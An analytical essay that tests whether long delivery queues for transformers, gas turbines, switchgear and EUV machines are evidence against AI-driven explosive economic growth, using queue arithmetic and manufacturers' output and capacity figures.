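# Do the Equipment Backlogs of the 2020s Count Against Explosive Economic Growth?

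## Explosive growth, scarce equipment and the argument that links them

In the 2020s, companies wait years for large power transformers and gas turbines. Demand for electricity has jumped, in good part because of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and the factories that make electrical equipment have not kept up. Some forecasters expect that AI able to do most human work would make world output grow many times faster than it does now. Others conclude from the long waits for equipment that physical production cannot expand nearly that fast, however capable the AI.

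### Growth of 30 percent a year

The fast scenario is called explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define it as a year in which inflation-adjusted world output is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes years in which the world economy is only recovering from a crash. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, so the threshold is roughly ten times the recent rate.

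At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 2.6 years at the explosive rate of 30 percent and about 23 years at the ordinary rate of 3 percent. Over six years, explosive growth multiplies output by 4.8, while ordinary growth adds 19 percent.

Suppose an economy needs a fixed number of transformers for each unit of output, and about 3 percent of them wear out every year. When output grows by 3 percent a year, factories must deliver new transformers equal to 6 percent of the existing stock each year, half of them as replacements. When output grows by 30 percent a year, they must deliver 33 percent of the stock. Moving from 3 to 30 percent growth therefore requires deliveries to rise five- or sixfold at the outset, and then by a further 30 percent every year. The supposition is crude, because people find ways to use less of a scarce thing, but it gives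 the scale of the problem.

The argument for explosive growth starts with labour. At present, investment can add machines and buildings but not workers, because the number of workers depends on the population. If AI could do any job a person does, investment could add workers too. A firm could spend its profits on more computers and robots, which would produce more output, and part of that output would pay for still more computers and robots. Some of the new AI workers would do research, and because everyone can use a new idea at once, doubling the workers and the machines could more than double what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu find that most standard growth models predict explosive growth under these conditions, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. They list land, energy and physical capital, which are hard to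 accumulate quickly, among the things that might prevent it.

### The equipment in short supply

Transformers, turbines, switchgear and lithography machines are physical capital of this kind.

Power transformers raise the voltage of electricity at power stations, so that it can travel long distances with little loss, and lower it at substations for factories, data centres and homes. Almost every new power plant and every large new customer therefore requires more transformers. In May 2026, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* put the wait for the largest units at more than 24 months. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) puts the usual wait for a large transformer before the pandemic at between 7 and 14 months.

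A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot gases spin blades that turn a generator. Data centre developers badly want turbines because they can supply a lot of steady power close to where it is needed. Delivery now takes five years, according to a Mitsubishi Power executive in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

Switchgear consists of the breakers, switches and fuses that connect and disconnect electrical circuits and cut the current when something goes wrong. No generator or data centre can safely join the grid without it. *Mind the gap*, a survey of the American market by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives an average wait for switchgear of 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025.

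Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Makers of the most advanced chips, including those that run AI, depend on these machines, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. There is therefore no market average to compare with the figures for grid equipment, and a chipmaker's wait depends on ASML's production schedule. Export controls also keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the machines at all.

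The waits for turbines, transformers and switchgear are lead times, measured from placing an order to receiving the equipment. They include any time the order spends waiting for production to start. A turbine that takes one year to build has a lead time of five years if the factory has already promised its next four years of work to other customers.

A manufacturer's backlog consists of the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. A slot reservation is a future place in the factory's schedule that a customer pays for before signing a firm order. Some companies count paid reservations in their backlog and others do not, which matters when comparing them. *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026), from the American turbine maker GE Vernova, lists 53 gigawatts of turbines in the backlog and, separately, 63 gigawatts in reservations.

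Capacity is the most that a factory or an industry can produce in a year with its present plant and staff. A turbine factory's capacity is measured in gigawatts per year, because its output is counted by the power its turbines can supply, which engineers also call capacity. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* puts the world's capacity to manufacture gas turbines at 60 to 70 gigawatts per year, against orders of 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

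### Two views of the waits

On the limit view, long waits for equipment reveal lasting limits on how fast physical production can expand. The view is appealing because equipment arrives late even though the buyers include some of the richest companies in the world. Rystad Energy expects spending on grids to pass $650 billion in 2026, twice the 2020 level, and Wood Mackenzie expects a gas turbine at the end of 2027 to cost almost three times what it cost in 2019. If buyers spending this much cannot get a large transformer delivered within two years, it is hard to see how the industries that supply them could multiply their output several times over in six.

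Santiago Gallino, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, states the view most sharply. Gallino writes that excitement about AI moves at the speed of software while infrastructure moves "at the speed of steel, copper, and concrete", and that this mismatch produces "a hard ceiling on growth". Gallino's example is PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, where data centres are expected to add five to seven gigawatts of demand a year while only two to three gigawatts of new generation come online. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, makes a similar case about transformers, arguing that the industry cannot build and deliver the equipment fast enough and that a lack of ambition or investment is not to blame.

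Elon Musk goes further and concludes from the hardware shortages that AI cannot scale very far on Earth. On Cheeky Pint, a podcast by the Stripe cofounder John Collison, he said that people who have lived in "software land" are about to have "a hard lesson in hardware". Turbine makers have sold their output through 2030, and Musk attributed the shortage to the blades and vanes inside the turbines. He said that only three companies in the world cast these parts and that everything else in a turbine is available 12 to 18 months sooner. For chips, he named ASML's machines as what China lacks.

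None of these three people holds the limit view in its full form. Gallino is writing about the build-out of AI over the next several years, not about world output, and expects the supply chain to catch up eventually. Dunlop is writing about the American grid. Musk is optimistic about growth. In the same interview, he predicts that solar-powered computers in orbit will escape the limit, and that within five years rockets will launch more AI capacity each year than the total then running on the ground. The claim that equipment waits count against explosive growth draws on all three but is stronger than any claim they make.

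On the adjustment view, the waits are a short-run response to unexpected demand and will shrink as capacity, substitutes and better methods arrive. Manufacturers do not build factories for orders they do not expect, so when such orders come, a queue forms and lasts at least as long as a new factory takes to build. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* describes a similar sequence for American transformers, with years of underinvestment in a low-margin business, then a sudden surge in construction and electrification, then the largest expansion of manufacturing in decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Collison's fellow interviewer, raised the same idea when he asked Musk about turbine companies, "They can make more turbines, right?"

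Erdil and Besiroglu argue more exactly that delays in building up capital prevent explosive growth only if the capital stock adjusts much more slowly than the rest of the economy would otherwise grow. If the world can expand its physical capital by 30 percent a year, the delays are no obstacle. Their precedent is China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years. Explosive growth would require twice that best rate, in a world where AI also helps with the building. They judge it unlikely that scarce inputs of this sort would block explosive growth, though they allow that growth might speed up for a while and stall before it reached 30 percent. Their argument, made in 2023, is about capital in general and does not discuss transformers or turbines individually.

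A third view is that the shortage is not real. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that a standard substation transformer can reach customers 12 to 14 months after they approve the drawings. He blames the utilities, whose lists of approved vendors keep other suppliers out. A broker has an obvious interest in saying so, and the magazine thought the claim difficult to check.

Both camps accept that the waits are long, and even Gallino thinks they will end. But they dispute how much one can infer about an economy in which AI does most of the work from a five-year wait in 2026, which followed a surge that manufacturers did not foresee.

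### The argument in six premises

The argument that late turbine deliveries imply a limit on world growth needs six premises, and people who make it in conversation tend to skip some of them.

1. Long queues show that an industry is expanding slowly. If turbine makers could raise their output quickly they would have done so by now, and the queue would have gone.

2. Output of the scarce equipment has in fact risen slowly. This is a claim about how many transformers and how many gigawatts of turbines have left the factories, and it could be true or false whatever the length of the queue.

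3. Manufacturers expand slowly because they have to, not because they choose to. On this premise a shortage of skilled workers, special steel or cast blades holds them back. The alternative is that they could build faster but fear owning idle factories when the boom ends.

4. Buyers cannot get round the scarce equipment. No other machine, fuel, supplier or design would serve them nearly as well, so a shortage of one item holds up everything that depends on it.

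5. Delays of this size are enough to prevent explosive growth. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would be 3.7 times as large by the time a turbine with a five-year lead time arrived. According to this premise, an economy that receives its equipment so late can never reach such a rate, or cannot keep it up.

6. Advanced AI would not shorten the delays much. It might speed up design and planning, but castings would still have to cool, concrete would still have to set, and somebody would still have to test the finished machine.

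If all six hold, even very capable AI could not make world output grow by 30 percent a year.

The argument can survive the loss of premise 1 as long as premise 2 holds, because a queue is only indirect evidence of slow expansion, while production figures are direct evidence. It needs every other premise. Manufacturers who expand slowly by choice might choose differently once explosive growth had begun and the profits were large enough. A buyer with a good substitute does not need the turbine. A delay may be a nuisance without being long enough to hold a whole economy's growth below 30 percent. And if AI could cut a five-year wait to one year, the waits of the 2020s would be weak evidence about an economy that had such AI.

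However, the burden is less lopsided than this suggests. Someone who holds the limit view only has to defend premises 2 to 6 for one machine that the economy could not manage without. Someone on the other side can pick whichever premise looks weakest, but has to find a weak one for every essential machine, including the EUV machine and the turbine blade.

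## What a delivery queue measures

A queue grows whenever orders exceed deliveries, which can happen because deliveries are slow or because orders have risen sharply. Long queues therefore don't by themselves show that an industry is expanding slowly, contrary to premise 1. Simple arithmetic shows how much we can learn from the length of the wait alone.

### The queue formula

Suppose a factory serves its customers in the order in which they signed. A new customer then has to wait until the factory has delivered everything already on its books, so the wait in years is roughly the backlog divided by yearly output:

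waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

Mathematicians call the general result Little's law. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, counting both orders and reservations, and expected its factories to reach 20 GW a year in the following quarter. At a constant 20 GW a year, the factories would need 5.8 years to clear the queue.

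But GE Vernova plans to raise output, to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it makes 10 GW in the second half of 2026 and intermediate amounts in 2027 and 2029, of 22 and 27 GW, it will have delivered 113 of the 116 GW by the end of 2030. A customer who signed in July 2026 would then wait about four and a half years. This estimate fits the company's order-taking. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was accepting reservations for delivery in 2031.

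If output grew by 30 percent a year from the same starting point, the queue would last only 3.5 years. To get this number, one adds up output from today until the total equals the backlog, which gives

W = ln(1 + rB/q) / r

Here W is the wait, B is the backlog, q is current annual output and r is the continuously compounded growth rate of output. For growth of 30 percent a year, r is ln 1.3, or 0.262. As r approaches zero, the formula reduces to B/q. The same 116 GW backlog can therefore mean a wait of nearly six years or of three and a half, depending on how fast output grows after the customer signs.

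The estimated wait is also only as reliable as the output figure. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace the queue would last almost ten years. One quarter is a poor guide to a year's output, but the example shows how easily two people can calculate very different waits from the same backlog.

The simple formula can also overstate the wait. Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* that Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in the summer of 2026 and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW over the year. Dividing the backlog by those deliveries gives a wait of about four and a half years, but Jaffe puts it at about three. Growth in deliveries explains part of the gap, since Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW in its latest quarter, a rate of 24 GW a year. Another part may be that some customers do not want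 a turbine as soon as possible. A developer whose site will not be ready until 2030 orders a turbine for 2030, which leaves an earlier slot for another customer.

### A long wait in a fast-growing industry

Now suppose orders, as well as output, grow by 30 percent a year. An industry starts where GE Vernova stood in July 2026, with output of 20 GW a year and 116 GW under contract. If orders start at about 50 GW a year, the wait stays at 3.5 years, because the factories will be producing 50 GW a year by the time those turbines are due.

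| Years from start | Output (GW a year) | Orders (GW a year) | Under contract (GW) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 116 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 34 | 85 | 196 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 74 | 187 | 431 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 276 | 695 | 1,599 | 3.5 |

In ten years this imaginary industry raises its output almost fourteenfold, yet every customer waits at least three and a half years. The wait could stay that long for as long as orders and output grew at the same rate. Buyers would keep complaining, and newspapers would report record backlogs every quarter.

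Short waits can also occur in a stagnant industry. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that turbine makers spent much of the past decade with more factory capacity than they could use. Buyers could presumably get turbines quickly in those years, but the manufacturers had no reason to expand.

So premise 1 is false as a general rule, and a long wait does not cap growth. Explosive growth depends on how fast output rises, and an industry with a wait of several years may be raising its output quickly, slowly or not at all.

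A lengthening queue is a little more informative. If output stays constant, the change in the wait each year, measured in years, is the ratio of orders to output, minus one. On Wood Mackenzie's estimates of worldwide orders and capacity, the wait for a gas turbine grows by seven to ten months a year. But the wait would also grow if makers were expanding rapidly and orders were growing even faster.

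GE Vernova's backlog seems to have grown because customers ordered many more turbines, not because the company became less able to make them. Its total under contract rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (Levin, 2026) puts it at 83 GW at the end of that year and 100 GW three months later. By June 2026 it had reached 116 GW, more than double the figure a year earlier.

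### Waiting for a slot and making the machine

Part of a lead time is the wait for a production slot, which would disappear if demand fell back or output caught up. A customer with nobody ahead in the queue would still have to wait while the factory casts, assembles and tests the machine.

Before the pandemic, buyers waited 7 to 14 months for large transformers, according to Fayyaz. Those waits included any time in the queue, so manufacturing took no longer than that. In 2026 buyers waited 24 months or more, and unless manufacturing has become slower, they probably spent at least 10 of those months in the queue.

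The limit for turbines is looser. Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years, while the Mitsubishi Power executive spoke of five. The two companies make similar machines, so one is unlikely to need two years longer than the other to build a turbine. At least two of Mitsubishi's five years are therefore probably queueing, and the true share may well be larger. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at Siemens Energy, said that customers will pay a premium for faster delivery, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). A premium can move an order up the schedule much more easily than it can speed up manufacturing.

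A backlog includes machines already being built. If a turbine took one year to make, about 20 GW of GE Vernova's 116 GW backlog would be in production, and work on the other 96 GW would not have started.

A long production time does not by itself stop an industry from growing quickly. Distillers who sell ten-year-old whisky can increase their sales by 30 percent a year if they filled 30 percent more casks each year a decade earlier. They have to take the risk of expanding long before they see the demand, but ageing does not limit how many casks they can fill.

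### What the totals include

Just over half of GE Vernova's 116 GW consists of reservations. At 20 GW a year, the firm orders alone would take 2.7 years to build. The share of reservations has barely changed since the autumn of 2025, when Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025) reported 29 GW of orders and 33 GW of reservations.

Siemens Energy leaves reservations out of its published backlog of 69 GW. S&P Global reports that the company expected 90 to 100 GW of total commitments by the end of its financial year in September 2026, so firm orders made up roughly 70 percent or more of that total. Siemens Energy has more firm orders than GE Vernova, although GE Vernova's published backlog, which includes reservations, is larger at 116 GW.

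Jaffe gives two figures for Mitsubishi's backlog, 32 and 35 GW, and doesn't divide either into orders and reservations. Penrod (2026), in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, uses the higher figure, which covers only the largest models.

Reservations generally reflect serious intent to buy. GE Vernova's customers turned 10 GW of them into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026, and Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within 6 to 12 months on average. GE Vernova started that quarter with 100 GW, signed 20 and shipped 3, which would have left 117 GW if no customers had cancelled. It reported 116 GW, so customers cancelled at most 3 GW, allowing for rounding.

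Duplicate orders are harder to detect. A developer who needs one turbine and fears a late delivery can reserve places with two makers, then give up whichever comes later. The makers' order books then show two turbines for one power plant. Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. GE Vernova has had few cancellations, but this is only weak evidence against shortage gaming, because a developer with two places has no reason to give one up until a large payment or a delivery date approaches.

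Precautionary orders can stretch a queue even when nobody orders the same thing twice. A utility that installs ten transformers a year needs ten on order at any time if delivery takes one year, and twenty if it takes two. When the wait grows from one year to two, the utility therefore places ten extra orders, although it uses no more transformers than before. If every utility does the same, manufacturers' orders double for a year, and the longer queue alarms buyers further. Some utilities may also stockpile spares, which adds orders without any new substations to put them in. These effects reverse when waits shorten. If delivery times fall back to one year, the utility can stop ordering for a year and still have enough transformers on the way.

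A backlog can also understate demand. Jaffe reports that Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, said data centres and American customers had taken so much capacity that many other buyers were postponing their decisions. These buyers may want turbines just as much, but they appear in no order book, and some of them would place orders if the queue shortened.

### Orders in the second half of 2026

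GE Vernova's turbine orders slowed in the autumn, as Martucci (2026) reported at the end of October in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* and Industrial Info Resources reported in *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. The company had signed contracts for 52 GW since the start of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian article based on a report by Datacenter Dynamics. Its total under contract rose by 17 GW in the first quarter, so it signed at least that much then. It signed another 20 GW in the second quarter, which leaves at most 15 GW for the third.

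This is a real drop, but the order book was still growing. Fifteen gigawatts a quarter would be 60 GW a year, three times the output GE Vernova was aiming for. In July the company expected to finish 2026 with at least 125 GW under contract, and by November it had raised that to at least 130 GW.

Demand may have cooled, or GE Vernova may have been running out of delivery dates to sell. In July its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told analysts that the company had already contracted more than half of its output for 2031, and that he needed more time before he could say when it would sell 2032. A maker that sells only a certain number of years ahead will take fewer orders once those years fill up, even if demand is strong. Prices favour the second explanation. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, and a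 maker would struggle to raise prices that much if its customers were losing interest. *GE Vernova* (2026), a German market note, reports that company-wide orders, which include grid equipment, rose by 96 percent to $29.3 billion in the third quarter.

Mitsubishi's order book also grew, from 23 GW in 2025 to 32 GW in the summer of 2026, according to the lower of Jaffe's two figures. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said demand for large turbines was in line with the company's expectations or slightly above them. Mitsubishi is doubling its capacity from the 2024 level, but Nishio cautioned that it was not immediately seeking twice as many orders.

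Siemens Energy is the most confident of the three about the long run. In June it raised its forecast for the world market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW. It attributes 70–80 GW of that to a base market, driven largely by countries replacing coal with gas, and much of the rest to data centres. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that by November the company's executives thought high demand could last through 2035. Turbine makers have an interest in saying so, and ten years is a long time to forecast in a market that recently had too many factories. But if Siemens Energy is right, customers may still be queueing in the middle of the 2030s. People may then take a decade of queues as proof of a limit, even if the makers have multiplied their output in the meantime.

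### Queues that survive high prices

Someone who holds the limit view can accept the arithmetic and point to prices instead. A shortage normally raises prices, which deters some buyers and rewards producers who make more, so the queue shrinks. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that turbine prices will almost triple between 2019 and 2027, yet the queues have grown. If such large increases have not produced enough turbines, supply must be hard to expand.

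This is a better argument than premise 1 because it is based on the price as well as the queue. It gives good reason to think that turbine makers cannot supply many more machines within two or three years, even to customers willing to pay 50% more. This is consistent with the adjustment view, under which new capacity also takes time.

The argument is weaker as evidence about longer periods. The price increases of 2026 apply mostly to turbines due for delivery around the end of the decade. Many of the turbines now leaving the factories fill orders placed some years ago at lower prices, so the makers have hardly begun to collect the higher prices that are supposed to encourage more supply. Makers could shorten the queue by charging still more, but some that remember the years of overcapacity may prefer to have several years of sales in hand before they buy new machinery. Jaffe reports that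 Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW a year will depend on whether future orders firm up. For a company that behaves this way, a long queue comes before the expansion and helps to justify it.

High prices and long queues can occur together whether or not output is growing. If makers doubled their output while customers tripled their orders, prices would rise and the queue would lengthen. The same would happen if output stood still and orders rose by half. One has to count the machines that leave the factories to tell these cases apart.

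## How fast equipment output has risen

Premise 2 is that output of the scarce equipment has risen slowly. We can test this by converting each maker's figures into a yearly growth rate and comparing it with 30 percent, the rate of explosive growth. If output multiplies by M over n years, the yearly rate is M^(1/n) − 1. Output that doubles in six years therefore grows by 12 percent a year, and output that doubles in three years grows by 26 percent.

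Some of the figures measure deliveries, others measure capacity, and many are based on announced plans, which companies can change. Much of what the trade press reports about output in 2030 comes from such plans.

Thirty percent is also a more lenient standard than it looks. Suppose, as before, that factories deliver transformers equal to 6 percent of the existing stock each year, half of them replacements. If deliveries then rise by 30 percent a year, the stock grows by about 11 percent in the fifth year and 22 percent in the tenth. The industry could eventually support explosive growth, but not within the first decade. If deliveries rise by only 11 percent a year, the stock never grows faster than 11 percent, and the economy can grow faster than the stock only by using fewer transformers per unit of output.

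### Gas turbines from GE Vernova

GE Vernova's targets of 20 GW a year in 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 amount to growth of about 11 percent a year. If output grew 30 percent a year from the same start, the company would reach 57 GW in 2030, almost twice its target.

The 20 GW is the annual rate that the company reached in the summer of 2026, not its deliveries for the whole year. In January its chief executive, Scott Strazik, assumed 2026 shipments in the "high teens" of gigawatts, according to the transcript published by MarketBeat (2026). If deliveries rise from 18 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030, they will grow by 14 percent a year. The company may not reach 18 GW in 2026, because it shipped 3 GW in the second quarter and would have to average 5 GW in the other three.

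Recent deliveries seem to have grown faster than is planned for the rest of the decade. GE Vernova (2026) shipped 29 gas turbines in the second quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Sixteen of them were aeroderivatives, small turbines adapted from aircraft engines, so gigawatts may have grown less than the number of turbines.

The order book gives a rough check. In December 2025 GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it had signed contracts for 12 GW in the third quarter and would sign somewhere in the low 20s in the fourth. Over those six months its total under contract rose by 28 GW, from 55 to 83. If customers cancelled little, the company must have delivered the difference, which is 5 to 8 GW in half a year, or 10 to 16 GW a year. Deliveries of 18 GW in 2026 would be about 12 percent above the top of that range and almost 40 percent above its midpoint.

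GE Vernova's output may be growing at close to the explosive rate in 2026, but one good year is weak evidence about the next four. After a decade of overcapacity, a manufacturer can raise output quickly by using its idle plant again, but then it has to install new equipment. GE Vernova has started to do so. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that the company had put about 325 new machines into its turbine factories by the middle of 2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year.

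### Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi and the world total

Siemens Energy is expanding faster than GE Vernova, at least until 2028. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reports that the company can make 35 large turbines a year and is due to add capacity for 15 more in 2027, an increase of 43 percent in roughly a year. Capacity for medium-sized turbines is due to rise from 80 to about 100 by 2028, or 12 percent a year. Total capacity in gigawatts would then rise by 25 to 43 percent over two years, depending on the mix of sizes, or 12 to 20 percent a year.

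Jaffe reports that the company has already added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025. If the present 80 includes those 30, capacity for this class has risen by 60 percent, again a jump over a short period. Morningstar's *Siemens Energy Targets Steeper Profit Gains Through 2030* (2026) reports a target of 12 to 14 percent company-wide revenue growth a year until the end of the decade. That revenue comes from grid equipment, wind turbines and maintenance as well as gas turbines. Some of the growth will presumably come from higher prices, so the company probably does not expect its physical output to grow faster than that.

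Mitsubishi's capacity would grow 26 percent a year if it doubled from its 2024 level by 2027, but only 12 percent a year if doubling took until 2030. The company's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August that the expansion was going smoothly.

BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* adds up the announced plans of 26 manufacturers with 44 assembly plants. Under those plans, world capacity would rise by 35 GW to 102 GW in 2030. This implies a starting capacity of about 67 GW, which is within Wood Mackenzie's range of 60 to 70 GW. Counting from 2026, capacity would grow by 11 percent a year, the same as GE Vernova's rate. At 30 percent a year, it would reach 191 GW by 2030.

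Growth varies by company and type of turbine. Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company, more than doubles its capacity because of American orders, and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines adds close to 80 percent. The Italian maker Ansaldo Energia and the American company Baker Hughes each add 28 percent. Capacity for heavy turbines, the kind in large power stations, rises by 59 percent, or 12 percent a year, while capacity for aeroderivatives rises by less than 9 percent a year. The three largest makers account for 28 of the 35 new gigawatts.

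These figures are for final assembly. BloombergNEF thinks that earlier stages of production, such as casting the blades, now limit deliveries. If so, output in 2030 could fall short of 102 GW. Output could also exceed 102 GW, because companies may announce further expansions before 2030. GE Vernova, for example, only added its 30 GW target in the summer of 2026.

Orders already exceed capacity. *Siemens Energy Accelerates Global Gas-Fired Power Development* (Ploch, 2026) reports that the company expects demand of 120 GW in 2030, with perhaps 20 GW more if data centres keep growing. If that is right, announced capacity would fall at least 18 GW short. But BloombergNEF warns that weaker AI demand, construction delays or cheaper batteries could leave manufacturers with idle plants, as earlier booms did.

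### Waits and prices for transformers

Waits for large transformers in the US tripled between 2021 and 2024. Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, gives an average wait of about 150 weeks for both power transformers and generator step-up transformers, which connect power plants to the grid. That implies a wait of about 50 weeks in 2021.

Waits then shortened slightly. In the second quarter of 2025, Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for power transformers at 128 weeks, ten weeks less than in the previous quarter. The wait for step-up transformers was 143 weeks, or 144 in the version that POWER Magazine published. People still quote these mid-2025 figures as current. In May 2026, Rystad Energy put the wait for the largest units at more than 24 months (104 weeks), which is consistent with either a further fall or no change.

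Waits can shorten because factories make more or because buyers order less. The clearest case of the second is the pole-top transformer, the small cylinder that supplies a few houses from a utility pole. The wait for these was already falling in 2024, while waits for larger units were still near their peak. According to Schwartz, utilities had stockpiled them through 2022 and 2023 and ordered less once their yards were full, so manufacturers caught up. The shorter wait supports the adjustment view in one respect, since panic buying had made the shortage look worse than it was, but it does not show that production can grow quickly.

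By contrast, the average wait for pad-mount transformers reached about 75 weeks in 2024 and was still rising in the second quarter of 2025. These transformers sit in metal boxes on the ground and serve shops, factories and housing developments. Wood Mackenzie expected demand from data centres, factories and vehicle charging to worsen the shortage of three-phase units, the kind that industrial customers use.

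Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. It attributes this partly to new factories and partly to weaker government support for renewable energy, which reduces orders because every wind or solar farm needs a step-up transformer. Since lower demand would account for some of the easing, it would be poor evidence against the limit view, even if waits fell back to a year.

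Transformer prices rose quickly at first and then appear to have levelled off. Schwartz found in 2024 that they had risen by 70 to 75 percent or more since 2020. POWER Magazine's 2025 figures show increases since 2019 of 77 percent for power transformers, 45 percent for step-up units, and up to 95 percent for some distribution transformers, the smaller kinds that supply local customers. If the two sets of figures cover similar machines, most of the increase came before 2024. Medium-voltage switchgear also cost 50 percent more in 2025 than in 2021, and circuit breakers cost 47 percent more.

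Only part of the rise in transformer prices went to steel, copper and wages. Schwartz reports that margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020 and made up about 20 percent of the cost of a unit. By those figures, manufacturers kept somewhat more than a third of the price increase as profit. These profits attracted new factories, but most will open only in the second half of the decade.

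### How much more equipment the grid suppliers make

Two Wood Mackenzie figures, both reported in POWER Magazine, allow an estimate of how fast the supply of power transformers has grown in the American market. Demand rose by 119 percent between 2019 and 2025, and supply in 2025 fell 30 percent short of demand. If supply matched demand in 2019, then supply in 2025 was 0.70 × 2.19, or 1.53 times its 2019 level, which is growth of about 7 percent a year.

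The same calculation for distribution transformers gives supply growth of 3 percent a year, because demand rose by 34 percent and supply fell 10 percent short. Both results depend on a consultancy's model of demand, and both include imports, which can rise when exporters divert machines from other countries. But the power transformer estimate would have to be very wrong for supply to have grown anywhere near 30 percent a year. Growth of 14 percent a year would have kept up with demand, and supply grew at about half that rate.

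Demand for step-up transformers grew much faster, by 25 percent a year, which is the closest any of these grid markets has come to the conditions of explosive growth. By 2025 buyers were waiting almost three years for one.

The estimates stop before most of the new American factories open. POWER Magazine lists almost $2 billion of investment since 2023. Siemens Energy and Eaton expect to start production at new plants in 2027, and Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia, planned as the country's largest for large power transformers, should be ready by 2028. Hitachi Energy is also nearly tripling output at a factory in Quebec, and Virginia Transformer is adding 70 percent at one in Georgia. These projects show that a transformer plant can expand this much when its owner decides to pay for it, though the industry as a whole won't necessarily grow as fast.

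The increases are smaller for a whole company. Ploch reports that Siemens Energy plans to raise its capacity for transformers and gas-insulated switchgear by about 50 percent by 2030, or 11 percent a year starting from 2026. That would be faster than the American market's growth of 7 percent, but only about a third of the explosive rate.

Switchgear makers can apparently speed up more easily. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of air-insulated switchgear in 2025 and planned to ship 10,500 in 2026, 17 percent more. It did this in existing factories by reorganising the work, adding shifts and using more robots, and it expects faster growth in 2027.

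Equipment revenue in the division that makes this switchgear has risen even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 36 percent higher than a year earlier, excluding Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova had recently taken full ownership of. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. If the company's prices rose by about 11 percent, the average yearly increase for medium-voltage switchgear in the American market between 2021 and 2025, the volume of equipment rose by about 23 percent. This is a guess from mixed data, but it suggests that a large maker of grid equipment can raise output by around a fifth in a year without waiting for new buildings.

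### EUV machines

ASML booked revenue for 48 EUV machines in 2025. Published counts for that year differ, perhaps partly because a machine can leave the factory in one year and enter the accounts in the next. About 65 machines are expected in 2026, an increase of 35 percent. If the 2025 count were anywhere from 44 to 50, the increase would still be between 30 and 48 percent, so the disagreement does not matter much here.

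In July 2026 ASML announced that it would keep growing at about this rate. It planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in each of the next two years, for both EUV machines and its older deep-ultraviolet models (Sterling and Vifflin 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). If deliveries grow as fast as capacity, they will rise from about 65 EUV machines in 2026 to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

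The increase for 2027 is firmer than the one for 2028. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML was still investigating the 2028 increase in July. By October it wanted that increase to exceed 30 percent, because it expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both years. The increase applies to low-NA machines, the standard EUV type, and not to the newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns.

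There are some signs that actual production is rising, as well as planned production. ASML sold 113 new lithography machines of all types in the third quarter of 2026, up from 86 in the second, though quarterly counts fluctuate and most of these machines were not EUV. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

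Four months before ASML announced the increases, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel forecast that the company would make little more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. That would be growth of about 12 percent a year from 65 machines in 2026, close to the rate that turbine makers plan. The announced increases would take ASML past 100 in 2028, two years earlier. If its output continued to grow by 30 percent a year until 2030, ASML would make 186 machines that year.

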